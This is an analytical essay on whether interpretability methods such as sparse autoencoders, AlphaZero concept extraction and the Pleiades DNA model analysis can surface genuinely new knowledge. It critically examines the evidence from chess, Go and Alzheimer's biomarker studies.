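Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations exactly from the first two directions, with values of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with a value of 5. The penalty on feature values is 7λ for the first solution and 5λ for the second, so training favors the single feature. The dictionary deliberately has more directions than the layer has activations, because a network may deal with many concepts overall even though only a few appear in any one input. Another version of the autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the K features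 with the largest values.

The autoencoder's features come without descriptions, and there are usually too many for people to examine. Researchers therefore often give a language model some inputs that strongly activate a feature and others that do not, and ask it what the first group has in common. The model then uses its description to predict which new inputs contain the concept, and researchers score the description by how well these predictions match the actual feature values.

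*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) combines this approach with the previous one. It trains sparse autoencoders on Leela Chess Zero and, following Schut and colleagues, looks for concepts in sequences of moves as well as in single positions.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Colin and colleagues saw the same problem in image networks. A feature that appears in only one autoencoder may reflect that autoencoder more than the network it describes.

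Other faults affect what a feature seems to mean. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. In feature absorption, a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that belong to a general one. For example, a feature for pinned pieces might stay inactive whenever the pinned piece is a knight, because another feature already covers pinned knights. Someone who studied only the first feature might conclude that the network has an odd concept of pins that leaves out knights. Researchers looking for unfamiliar concepts could easily mistake such an artefact for a discovery.

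### What "unknown" means

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) also describes two large tests in which sparse autoencoders failed to beat simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Those that used an autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the language model's own activations. Wu and colleagues tried to detect 500 concepts, and four simpler methods beat the autoencoder. The autoencoder was also worse than plain instructions at making a model write about a chosen subject. After results like these, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

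Peng and colleagues reply that all these tasks start from a concept the researcher has already chosen. The autoencoder helps little with them, because its features contain no more information than the activations they come from. They argue that the autoencoder is more useful when the researcher does not know which concept to look for, because it provides a long but manageable list of candidates.

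Their main example is a study of news headlines. The researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, picked out the features that predicted how many readers responded, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, and people rated them as more helpful. In another example, researchers at Anthropic studied a language model writing a rhyming couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". They found a feature for that word active at the end of the first line, before the model had begun the second. Experiments that changed the activations supported the idea that the model plans its rhymes.

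The evidence is promising, but not all of it is independent, because the five people who wrote the main study also wrote the position paper. Other groups have used the same approach to find differences between language models. One found that the larger of two versions of a model handles archaic spellings better.

People already have all of these concepts, and Peng and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer to a question. Everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not know that it makes people click on headlines. In Schut and colleagues' terms, surprise lies in the overlap between human and machine knowledge, and only its connection with clicks is new. Finding such a connection can be a real scientific result, but it does not show that sparse autoencoders can find concepts that people lack.

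Peng and colleagues also point out that researchers can check a discovery without relying on the autoencoder. They can mark which headlines fit the concept's description and test whether those headlines attract more readers. This protects them from many of the autoencoder's errors. The check works only if a person or a language model can recognise the concept from its description, which is least likely when the idea is new to everyone.

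### How a label can hide a new concept

Automatic labelling tends to make unfamiliar features look familiar. For example, *Discover-then-Name* (2024) fits a sparse autoencoder to the image network CLIP and names the resulting features from a large vocabulary. CLIP represents both pictures and words, so a program can find the word whose representation best matches each feature. Some word is always the best match, even if none is a good one, so a feature for something that has no name is labelled with the closest available word.

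A language model that writes its own descriptions has more freedom, but a similar problem arises. If a feature is active in 200 chess positions, and White is attacking the king in 170 of them, the model would probably label it "attack on the king", which would be right for 85% of the positions. The other 30 would look like errors, and might be, but they could also be positions where the network detects the same opportunity without an attack. Those positions would be the interesting part of the concept. McGrath and colleagues learned what their probe's worst predictions had in common only by looking at the positions themselves.

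Researchers make this problem worse if they keep only the features with high label scores. A feature scores high when existing words describe it well, so this filter removes the features most likely to represent new concepts, along with many meaningless ones.

A better test of a description is whether it helps with new cases. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) scores explanations of chess moves by how well their motifs carry over to other positions. A label like "attack on the king" could fail this test even if it fits most of the examples. Leading language models did surprisingly badly because they often described superficial features of the board. The paper's own method, BinProp, has the same models look for properties that appear after one move but not after the alternative. It nearly tripled the average score and found useful concepts in Go, draughts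 and shogi. But BinProp also expresses its motifs in ordinary language, so it is better suited to new combinations of familiar ideas than to ideas people have no words for.

Schut and colleagues explain that it is hard to judge from a description whether a concept is new, because the words already have meanings and so any description will resemble existing concepts. They describe one of their concepts as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that such labels oversimplify. In one prototype, most players would continue an attack on the king with a rook capture, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Every player knows that pieces can switch to the other side of the board, but the description leaves out how AlphaZero recognises that this is the moment to do it.

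To learn more about a concept without naming it, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* connects it to others in a graph. An arrow joins two concepts if the strength of one helps to predict the strength of the other across a set of positions. One new concept, for instance, is linked to space and to recapturing pieces. Students who learned a concept improved more on the concepts linked to it than on others, so the links carry some information. But the graph contains 29% of all possible arrows, which gives each of its 791 concepts about 228 outgoing links on average. A list that long does not define a concept, and the paper discusses only the strongest links.

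A feature with a poor label could therefore be a new concept, a mixture of several old ones or a fault in the autoencoder. Researchers can tell these apart without relying on words by using examples of the feature to teach a student. If the examples help the student with cases it has not seen, and the feature reappears when researchers refit the autoencoder, its poor label is a reason to study it further.

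## Whether people can learn the concepts

Schut and colleagues also tried the prototypes on four grandmasters, since people might not learn from them as a weaker copy of AlphaZero had. All four held or had held a world championship title and ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. The team suspected that only players at the limit of human knowledge could learn ideas beyond it. The players' strength also makes it less likely that an improvement comes from learning something every champion already knows.

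### The grandmaster study

Each player in the study first tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. The player then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's line of play. Finally, the player tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

The team split the puzzles at random between the opening and closing tests. They gave no explanations in words and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. Each player worked on different concepts, for a total of 13 across all players.

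| Player | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The journal version lists the last player's score after studying as 7 of 15, but the gain it reports, 6 percentage points, fits 7 of 16. The preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, gives 44%, which also fits 7 of 16. With 7 of 16, the total after studying is 24 of 52, or 46%.

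All four players improved. If studying had no effect and ties were impossible, all four would improve one time in 16. The results for individual concepts are similarly encouraging but not decisive. Players did better on eight concepts, equally well on three and worse on two. If the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

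Schut and colleagues call the result statistically significant, based on an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept and a standard error of 0.12. But the standard error cannot be that small. An average gain of 0.85 over 13 concepts is a total of 11 puzzles. With eight gains and two losses, the spread is smallest if five concepts gained two puzzles each, three gained one, and two lost one. Even then the standard error is about 0.3, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not seven as the printed figures imply.

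They describe the study as a proof of concept and ask for a larger one.

### Other explanations for the improvement

The puzzles in the closing test may have been easier than those in the opening test. A random split prevents deliberate bias, but with only four puzzles per concept in each test, luck can make a large difference. Each concept went to only one player, so the difficulty of its puzzles can't be checked against anyone else's results. The team could have reduced this problem by giving each set of concepts to two players and swapping the opening and closing puzzles for one of them.

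The players may also have come to expect that the natural move would usually be wrong. AlphaZero's choice is often surprising in the positions the study used, and a player could notice this after seeing a dozen of them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, but argue that players at this level should be harder to prime than weaker players because they already search for such moves routinely.

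This reply is only partly convincing. In a tournament game, the natural move is usually good, and a player with limited time has reason to trust it. In these puzzles it was often wrong, and strong players should notice that quickly. The player with the largest gain had missed all 12 initial puzzles and so had the clearest evidence that they needed to change their approach.

The team trained some of the AI students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which controlled for this kind of general improvement. The human study had no similar control group, such as players who studied other AlphaZero puzzles before taking the same final test.

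Scoring answers by agreement with AlphaZero is reasonable because it plays better than any person, but a different move may be nearly as good. A player could learn which moves AlphaZero tends to choose, and so match it more often, without playing any better. It would also help to measure how much each answer worsened the player's position, using an independent engine. A player whose mistakes became smaller would have learned something useful even if the number of exact matches stayed the same.

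Some of the study's limitations could have hidden a real effect. The champions had a fixed amount of time to study, and Schut and colleagues think more time might have led to deeper insights. The players also could not ask questions. A player who sees only AlphaZero's preferred line has to guess what was wrong with the alternative, so the team suggests letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why it rejected them.

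### A concept that one player learned

One concept involves a quiet move that later allows an unusual sacrifice. In the first of its puzzles, the grandmaster placed a bishop on e3 (9.Be3), which follows the usual advice to bring out pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero placed the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, on g5 (9.Bg5). Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3.

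This seems to accomplish nothing, because the bishop is on the square the grandmaster chose and it is again Black's turn. The only difference is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

The difference matters a few moves later. In the line that AlphaZero calculated, Black castles and the two sides exchange pieces on d4, leaving White's queen there. Black then moves a knight to g4, which frees a bishop to take the queen. White ignores the threat and captures the knight with a pawn. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop.

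White has given up a queen, worth nine points by the values beginners learn, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. Players usually sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain such as checkmate, but here White just continues to bring out pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and White has the better position. If the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would leave White in a losing position.

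In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a modest queen move (21.Qd2). In one continuation, five moves later, White gives up the pawn that shields its king, gains space and gets the better position. The grandmaster called the queen move useful because it stops a knight from advancing and protects a pawn, but called the later pawn advance "not natural".

The grandmaster missed AlphaZero's idea in both positions. The player solved none of four puzzles on this concept before studying and two of four afterwards. The claim that the player learned the concept is based on that gain, which is weak evidence. Schut and colleagues also admit that it is not obvious what the examples have in common, or why they should form one concept for AlphaZero. If the player did learn the concept, it may have become the kind of skill Polanyi described, which a person can use without being able to state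 it.

The preprint also describes a concept that a player did not learn. The player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle, a pawn advance to g4, but missed its move in another, a pawn advance to a4. These squares are on opposite sides of the board, so any idea connecting the two moves must be fairly abstract. The player may have missed the connection, or the vector may not represent a single idea. Schut and colleagues also list ordinary reasons for a lower score, including harder puzzles and overthinking. One player's answers to a few puzzles are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

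### New knowledge or new priorities

Schut and colleagues think the concepts mostly combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Human players learn which ideas tend to matter in which kinds of position, and use these expectations to guide their search for a move. AlphaZero formed its own connections between positions and ideas. It gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other.

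They suggest that different goals may also play a part. AlphaZero's training rewarded the best possible result against an equally strong opponent. People play against opponents who get tired, run short of time and make mistakes, so a move that is slightly worse in theory may be the better choice if it gives them difficult problems. When a grandmaster and AlphaZero disagree for this reason, the grandmaster is not missing any knowledge.

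The useful knowledge in AlphaZero's play is when the usual priorities should give way, so a short instruction to change priorities, such as "worry less about material", would not teach enough. The queen sacrifice works with the pawn on h6 but fails with the pawn on h7. A player who simply valued the queen less would make the sacrifice in both cases and lose one of the games.

In this example, however, AlphaZero may have found those conditions by calculation. Its search could compare the line with the pawn on either square, without the network encoding any general rule for when such a sacrifice works. The grandmaster may be able to carry over to other positions only the habit of considering a quiet move that provokes a weakness, which is useful but much less than a rule for when the plan succeeds.

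These concepts look like new combinations of familiar ideas rather than missing ideas. People already have words for provoking a weakness, sacrificing a queen and gaining space. The grandmasters could also discuss the moves and puzzles in ordinary chess language, even though they called some of the moves "something new" and described the puzzles as very complicated.

### What Go players learned from watching programs

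Players had been learning from superhuman programs for years before anyone tried to teach them concepts extracted from a network. Go is a good game for studying this because its players had no superhuman program to learn from before 2016. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes such programs as now ubiquitous in serious study, both as tutors and for reviewing games. They are far stronger than the players who learn from them. The self-taught AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while no person has exceeded 3,900. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would score about one point in 1,600 games against it.

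Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each move and compared it with the chance after the program's own choice. The players' decisions hardly improved until 2016, and then they got better. Moves never seen in earlier games also became more common and more closely associated with good decisions.

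The timing suggests that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes two further studies that support this. Choi and colleagues found that decision quality in Go stayed fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. Decision quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained much more than older ones.

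The other study, also by Shin and colleagues, compared professionals who could use such programs with players in the Korean Army who could not. Only those with access improved significantly. The soldiers are close to the comparison group that the grandmaster study lacked, although they may also have had less time to practise.

Players could have improved just by copying a program's moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites an analysis that replayed 300 years of Go matches with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The players' moves matched the program's choices increasingly often over that period, and agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became available to the public. Players can memorise a computer's move that is new to human games, so an increase in novelty does not prove that they understood the moves they played.

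Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation could account for the improvement. They think the programs improved players' decisions by encouraging them to break with tradition and explore. A player who has only memorised a sequence has nothing to follow once the opponent leaves it, so the quality of play after that point is a better sign of understanding than the opening moves.

### Why chess players seem to have gained less

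In chess, the evidence for learning from neural networks is weaker. Bilalić and colleagues studied three groups for each year from 1985 to 2021: the 20 highest-rated players, the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65. They analysed 11.6 million moves by these players and their opponents, leaving out the first ten moves of each game, which players at this level know by heart. For every remaining move up to move 60, they measured how much it reduced the player's chances compared with Stockfish 16's choice. This avoids the main weakness of counting exact matches, because a move almost as good as the engine's barely reduces the player's chances.

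The best players improved over the four decades, and their accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the best engine available to them. On its own this is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because any two quantities that rise over the same decades will be correlated. A comparison from the 1980s is more informative. According to Bilalić and colleagues, Gaessler and Piezunka found that West German players, who had steady access to chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, who did not.

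For neural networks, Bilalić and colleagues found no significant effect on the best players. Accuracy in this group began to rise in the mid to late 1990s, levelled off in the early 2010s, and declined towards the end of the decade. (One sentence in their introduction claims a marked improvement in the late 2010s, but their results do not support it.)

The result is surprising because some leading players believe AlphaZero changed their game. In 2019 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, credited AlphaZero with making him "a very different player in terms of style". A new style may help without being more accurate, because opponents are unprepared for it, and a comparison with an engine would not show that advantage.

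Chess players also had less left to learn from machines than Go players did. Chess engines that ordinary players could buy reached the level of the best people between 2002 and 2006, more than a decade before AlphaZero, whereas Go players had no superhuman engine until neural networks arrived. Chess players then had little time to absorb the new ideas before the data end in 2021. DeepMind released only ten of AlphaZero's games in December 2017 and another 200 about a year later. The open-source Leela Chess Zero, which anyone could use, appeared in 2018.

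Other researchers have asked whether players are adopting AlphaZero's ideas, and Schut and colleagues cite one such paper, *AlphaZero Ideas* (González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta, 2022). Accuracy alone cannot show whether they are, because a player could adopt an idea and use it in the wrong positions.

### What interpretability adds to watching games

Go players improved without anyone examining a network's internals, so a method that does so has to offer something more. Schut and colleagues argue that people who study a program's games by hand tend to see them in terms of ideas they already have. A concept vector can group positions that nobody would have thought to compare. It can also make study more efficient, since the grandmasters saw only four worked examples of each concept, while a Go professional could consult a program for years.

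However, the grandmasters also learned only from moves. They did not see AlphaZero's activations, and the puzzles were unlabeled, so they did not know which ones shared a concept. AlphaZero's internals affected the lesson only through the choice of puzzles. Interpretability deserves credit for the improvement only if these puzzles teach players more than other positions from AlphaZero's games would.

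Prototypes taught AI students better than random positions did, which gives some reason to expect the same of people. But nobody made this comparison with the grandmasters. They might have improved as much with positions a good coach selected, or with positions where AlphaZero's move differs from the one most grandmasters would play. Selecting either kind requires no access to the network's activations.

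Orgad and colleagues count the chess study as a demonstrated use of interpretability, but they also ask in their checklist whether a method does better than standard alternatives. Schut and colleagues provided such a comparison for the AI students. Their experiment with people did not include the standard alternative, which is ordinary study with an engine.

Suppose ordinary AlphaZero puzzles raised players' scores from 25% to 35%, and prototypes raised them to 46%. By a rough calculation, researchers would need about 310 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 35% and 46% at the usual 5% significance level. If each player attempted 12 puzzles, that would take 26 players per group, or more if answers from the same player or on the same concept were correlated.

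There are too few world champions to recruit 52 of them. Researchers could recruit weaker grandmasters, but those players might improve by learning ideas that champions already have. Researchers could instead ask a few champions to judge whether the ideas are new, and test on a larger group of strong players whether the prototypes teach the ideas better than other examples do.

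## Reading biological and medical models for new findings

Chess players can learn from AlphaZero's games because they can interpret the moves. People can often learn less from a biological model's output, which may be a single number, such as the probability of a disease, computed from millions of DNA fragments. Nobody can tell by looking at the fragments what the number depends on, so researchers have a stronger reason to study the network itself.

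A claim about a protein or a drug can also be tested in a laboratory, where the result does not depend on the model. If the model has only picked up a quirk of its data, the experiment should not support the claim. In the grandmaster study, by contrast, AlphaZero supplied both the lessons and the correct answers.

Machine-only knowledge is harder to identify. Most of what people know about biology is in print, but there is so much of it that researchers may call a finding "new" only because they missed an earlier report.

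### Two findings that passed laboratory tests

Researchers learned new biology from neural networks before sparse autoencoders were common. One example concerns transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA and help switch genes on or off. Each recognises a short pattern of DNA letters, called a motif, but most copies of a motif in the genome have no protein attached. Biologists suspected that binding depends on how neighbouring motifs are arranged, but the rules were hard to work out. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription-factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, trained a network called BPNet to predict from the DNA sequence where four of these proteins bind in mouse stem cells.

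The researchers identified the motifs by calculating how much each letter contributed to the predictions and grouping the patterns that recurred. They then placed pairs of motifs at different distances in artificial sequences and recorded how the network's predicted binding changed. The protein Nanog preferred spacings that matched the turns of the DNA helix, about 10.5 letters each. The network also predicted that cooperation between proteins often works mainly in one direction. For example, Sox2 helps Nanog bind much more than Nanog helps Sox2. The team tested this cooperation by changing individual letters of the motifs in cells with CRISPR gene editing, and the results supported the prediction.

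The other example is a class of antibiotics. Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and whether they harmed human cells. They trained networks on these measurements and used them to score about 12 million further compounds. They then used a version of AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search to look in each promising compound for a small part of the molecule that was enough by itself to produce a high score. Compounds that shared such a part formed a candidate class.

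The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Those that worked were more common in the candidate classes than elsewhere, so the parts the search had picked out helped predict which molecules kill bacteria. One class was active against MRSA, a strain that resists many common antibiotics, and reduced the infection in mice. The part that compounds in a class share can help chemists choose which variants to make next, whereas a list of high-scoring compounds would have given them only individual molecules to try.

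Both teams started with a narrow question and trained a network on measurements made to answer it. Building a foundation model is more ambitious, because the model learns from broad data before anyone has chosen a question.

### How Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease

The most detailed attempt to get a new medical finding out of a foundation model concerns cell-free DNA, the fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. The fragments' lengths follow a pattern because DNA in a cell winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, which shield it from the enzymes that cut it. According to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations*, about 147 base pairs (pairs of DNA letters) wrap around the spool and another protein holds about 20 more in place. The most common fragment length in blood plasma is therefore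 about 167 base pairs. Fragments from tumours are generally shorter.

Many fragments also carry methyl groups, small chemical tags that affect which genes a cell uses. The pattern of tags, called methylation, differs between cell types and can help identify where a fragment came from.

The company Prima Mente built Pleiades to model both the DNA sequence and its methylation. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, a 2025 preprint, describes three versions, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They learned from 1.9 trillion tokens, each standing for a DNA letter or a methyl group. To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente added a classifier that combines the representations of all the DNA fragments from each region of the genome, then combines the regions into a single representation of the person.

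Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, describes how Goodfire and its customer Prima Mente studied this classifier. Goodfire sells interpretability tools. The classifier had learned from the blood samples of 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of them diagnosed with Alzheimer's. The samples yielded more than 30 billion fragments, or about 370 million per person.

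The researchers began with probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes accurately recovered a fragment's methylation and length, but recovered its location in the genome less easily. The length result is unsurprising because the model processes each fragment letter by letter. As in chess, a successful probe does not show whether the classifier uses the information the probe recovers.

To find out what the classifier uses, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and applied gradient attribution. This method estimates how much the output would change if a feature's value changed slightly, and uses the estimate to divide the prediction among the features. For instance, if increasing a feature by 1 would raise the output by 0.2, and the feature has a value of 3, a simple version credits it with 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and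 all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

The researchers had expected methylation to dominate, so they looked at how Pleiades represents length by compressing the fragments' representations to three dimensions. The fragments formed a U-shaped curve, ordered from short to long, that bent differently near certain lengths. Goodfire connects two of these lengths, 147 and 167 base pairs, to the nucleosome and suggests that the model represents such lengths more precisely than others. The details are uncertain because the study describes 167 as a point of minimum curvature in one place and as a peak in another. Either way, biologists already knew that both lengths were special.

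### Replacing the network with 11 measurements

The researchers next tested whether a much simpler model could detect the disease from fragment length alone. They chose seven summaries of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than the stretch of DNA wrapped around a nucleosome. They calculated each one in 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements per person.

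Differences in how staff handle blood samples can change fragment lengths in ways unrelated to disease. To reduce this problem, the researchers replaced each measurement with its rank among the same person's regions. Suppose the average lengths in three regions are 160, 165 and 170 base pairs, which gives them ranks 1, 2 and 3. If poor storage shortens all the fragments by 5 base pairs, the ranks stay the same. Ranks do not help if storage affects some regions more than others.

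With 2,478 measurements and only 81 people, many measurements will seem related to the disease by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, about 124 would pass even if none were connected with it. The researchers therefore drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept only the measurements that the selection procedure chose in at least 90 of them. They used the remaining eleven in a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

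Resampling removes measurements that depend on a few unusual people. It is less useful against a coincidence found across the whole group, because every resample comes from the same 81 people. Testing whether the 11 measurements work more generally requires a different group.

Goodfire calls this step distillation. Strictly, a distilled model reproduces the behaviour of the original, but this regression seems to have learned from the diagnoses rather than from Pleiades's predictions. Its success would show that fragment length helps detect Alzheimer's. The evidence that Pleiades itself relies on length comes from the attribution.

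### Results in a second group of people

The researchers tested the regression on 25 people from OPTIMA, another Oxford project on memory and ageing. They measured its performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the same measure as the AUC in the X-ray studies. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person.

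For example, suppose three patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three healthy people score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a patient with a healthy person. The first patient outscores all three healthy people, and the other two patients outscore two each. The AUROC is therefore (3 + 2 + 2)/9 = 7/9, or about 0.78, the same AUROC that the 11 measurements achieved in the test group.

For comparison, the researchers applied the same selection procedure to methylation measurements and to estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

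| Measurements used | AUROC in the test group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Length does better than guessing, which would score 0.5. But the group is small, so the intervals are wide, and the data fit anything from a nearly useless test to an excellent one. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of one person with the disease and one without, and the improvement from 0.78 to 0.84 would come from ranking about nine more pairs correctly.

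The advantage of length over methylation is also uncertain. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the gap of 0.23 is about 1.4 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. Narrowing the interval around 0.78 to plus or minus 0.05 would take about 160 patients and 160 healthy people, by a standard formula.

An AUROC of 0.78 would also be too low for screening. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, as is usually assumed, the test could find 70% of patients while wrongly flagging about 29% of healthy people. If 100 of 1,000 people tested have the disease, it would flag 70 patients and about 260 others, so only about one in five people flagged would be ill. For a rough comparison, a press release from Circular Genomics (2026), which is developing a rival test, reports an AUROC of 0.877 for p-tau217, an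 established protein marker in blood, in a different group of people.

Pleiades itself may be much more accurate. The trade magazine GEN reports that it detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with an "89% success rate", which rose to 97% when it was combined with protein markers. The article does not define success, so these figures can't be compared directly with an AUROC. If the 11 measurements lose much of the network's accuracy, they leave out part of what Pleiades learned.

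### What else could produce the length signal

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may predict the diagnosis because it reflects something else that differed between patients and healthy people. The same concern applies to the X-ray models, which predicted race partly from the way hospitals take the images.

Food is one possibility. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, a review of research on fragment patterns, reports an experiment where the share of short fragments rose within 30 minutes of a meal and had fallen after two hours. If patients with memory problems tended to visit the clinic at a different time of day from healthy volunteers, a classifier could partly be detecting how recently people had eaten. The review also warns that collection tubes, centrifuge settings and laboratory enzymes can all distort fragment patterns.

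Age is less likely to explain the result in the training group, where patients and healthy people were similar in age and sex. But the test group differed in age from the training group, and fragment patterns change somewhat with age.

The researchers also tested their final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where its AUROC was 0.51. They take this to mean that the pattern is specific to Alzheimer's rather than common to diseases that damage the brain. It could equally mean that the classifier fails on any samples from a different source. For example, if the classifier relied on a bias in how the Oxford clinics collected blood, it would also fail on the Parkinson's data, which would lack that bias. Testing both diseases on samples collected in the same way would distinguish these explanations.

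### How new the finding is

On its website, in *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, Goodfire calls this "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model. Its research post more modestly describes the work as an early proof of concept.

Fragment length was already a well-known marker in cancer research. Goodfire cites a 2019 study of fragment patterns in cancer patients, and claims novelty only for applying the idea systematically to Alzheimer's. The review of fragment patterns describes an exploratory Alzheimer's study, which Santamaria and colleagues presented as a conference abstract in 2020. Patients and healthy older people had similar total amounts of cell-free DNA, but patients had less at two of the typical lengths, about 166 and 500 base pairs. Goodfire's post is therefore not quite right that earlier research had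 linked the disease to methylation but not to fragment length.

The link between fragment length and Alzheimer's had therefore already been published, though only in a short abstract that was easy to miss. The new part is the more specific proposal that ranking the fragment lengths in certain regions of the genome against each other can identify patients.

Goodfire calls interpretability's contribution "hypothesis triage", meaning deciding what to test first. This is a sensible use, but the study is a weak demonstration of it. The researchers ended up comparing three groups of measurements, and someone without access to Pleiades could have run the same three regressions and seen that length did best. Interpretability would save more effort if there were hundreds of plausible groups, or if the important measurement were one that nobody would think to calculate.

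### What has followed

No independent test of the 11 measurements seems to have appeared by October 2026. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* says that experimental validation is under way and that a publication will follow. According to GEN, Prima Mente is also using Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom, which could provide a much larger group of patients. The Pleiades paper, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, has gone through peer review for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Its abstract mentions tasks involving cell-free DNA but not Alzheimer's.

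Other groups have studied fragment patterns without using Pleiades. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* comes closest to a confirmation. It examined 1,446 people and detected Alzheimer's from fragment patterns in an analysis of 645, though its summary gives no measure of accuracy. The researchers used many properties besides length, such as where fragments end and which repeated sequences they contain. The study supports the general idea that Alzheimer's changes how DNA in the blood breaks up, but it does not replicate the classifier.

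A smaller study, *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease*, compared 35 patients with 35 healthy people and found median fragment lengths of 167 and 165 base pairs, a difference chance could easily produce. This does not contradict the Alzheimer's classifier, which uses differences between regions. If fragments became shorter in some regions and longer in others, the overall median could stay the same. The result does suggest that average length alone would not be enough to diagnose anyone.

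Fragment patterns also seem to change in many other illnesses. *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases* covers 1,576 people, including some with vascular, autoimmune and neurodegenerative conditions, and presents a classifier that detected liver disease in a separate validation group of 221. Johns Hopkins Medicine's announcement of the research, *AI-Based Liquid Biopsy May Detect Liver Fibrosis, Cirrhosis and Chronic Disease Signals* (2026), suggests that the method may also detect the general burden of chronic disease. This is encouraging for Alzheimer's testing but also complicates it, because older patients often have several illnesses and a test would have to distinguish the effects of Alzheimer's from those of the others.

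The poor result for methylation may not hold up. In August 2026, Renew Biotechnologies (2026) announced a study of 137 blood samples in which models based on methylation reached AUCs above 0.85 for Alzheimer's and related diseases. This is a company's press release about its own product, and the figure would be too optimistic if it came from the samples used to fit the models. But Renew's chief executive, Chad Pollard, is the first author of one of the earlier methylation studies that Goodfire names as a point of comparison. Goodfire calculated its own methylation measurements and put them through the selection procedure it had used for length, rather than running that study's test. Its 0.55 therefore shows that one way of using methylation failed in 25 people, and a method that looks for DNA from particular types of neuron could still work.

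### Features in protein and genome models

In most studies of sparse autoencoders in biology, researchers train an autoencoder on a large model and look for features that correspond to something biological, rather than aiming at a diagnosis. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reviews several such studies. In protein models such as ESM-2, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, researchers have used autoencoders to find features for binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules, and for common structural patterns.

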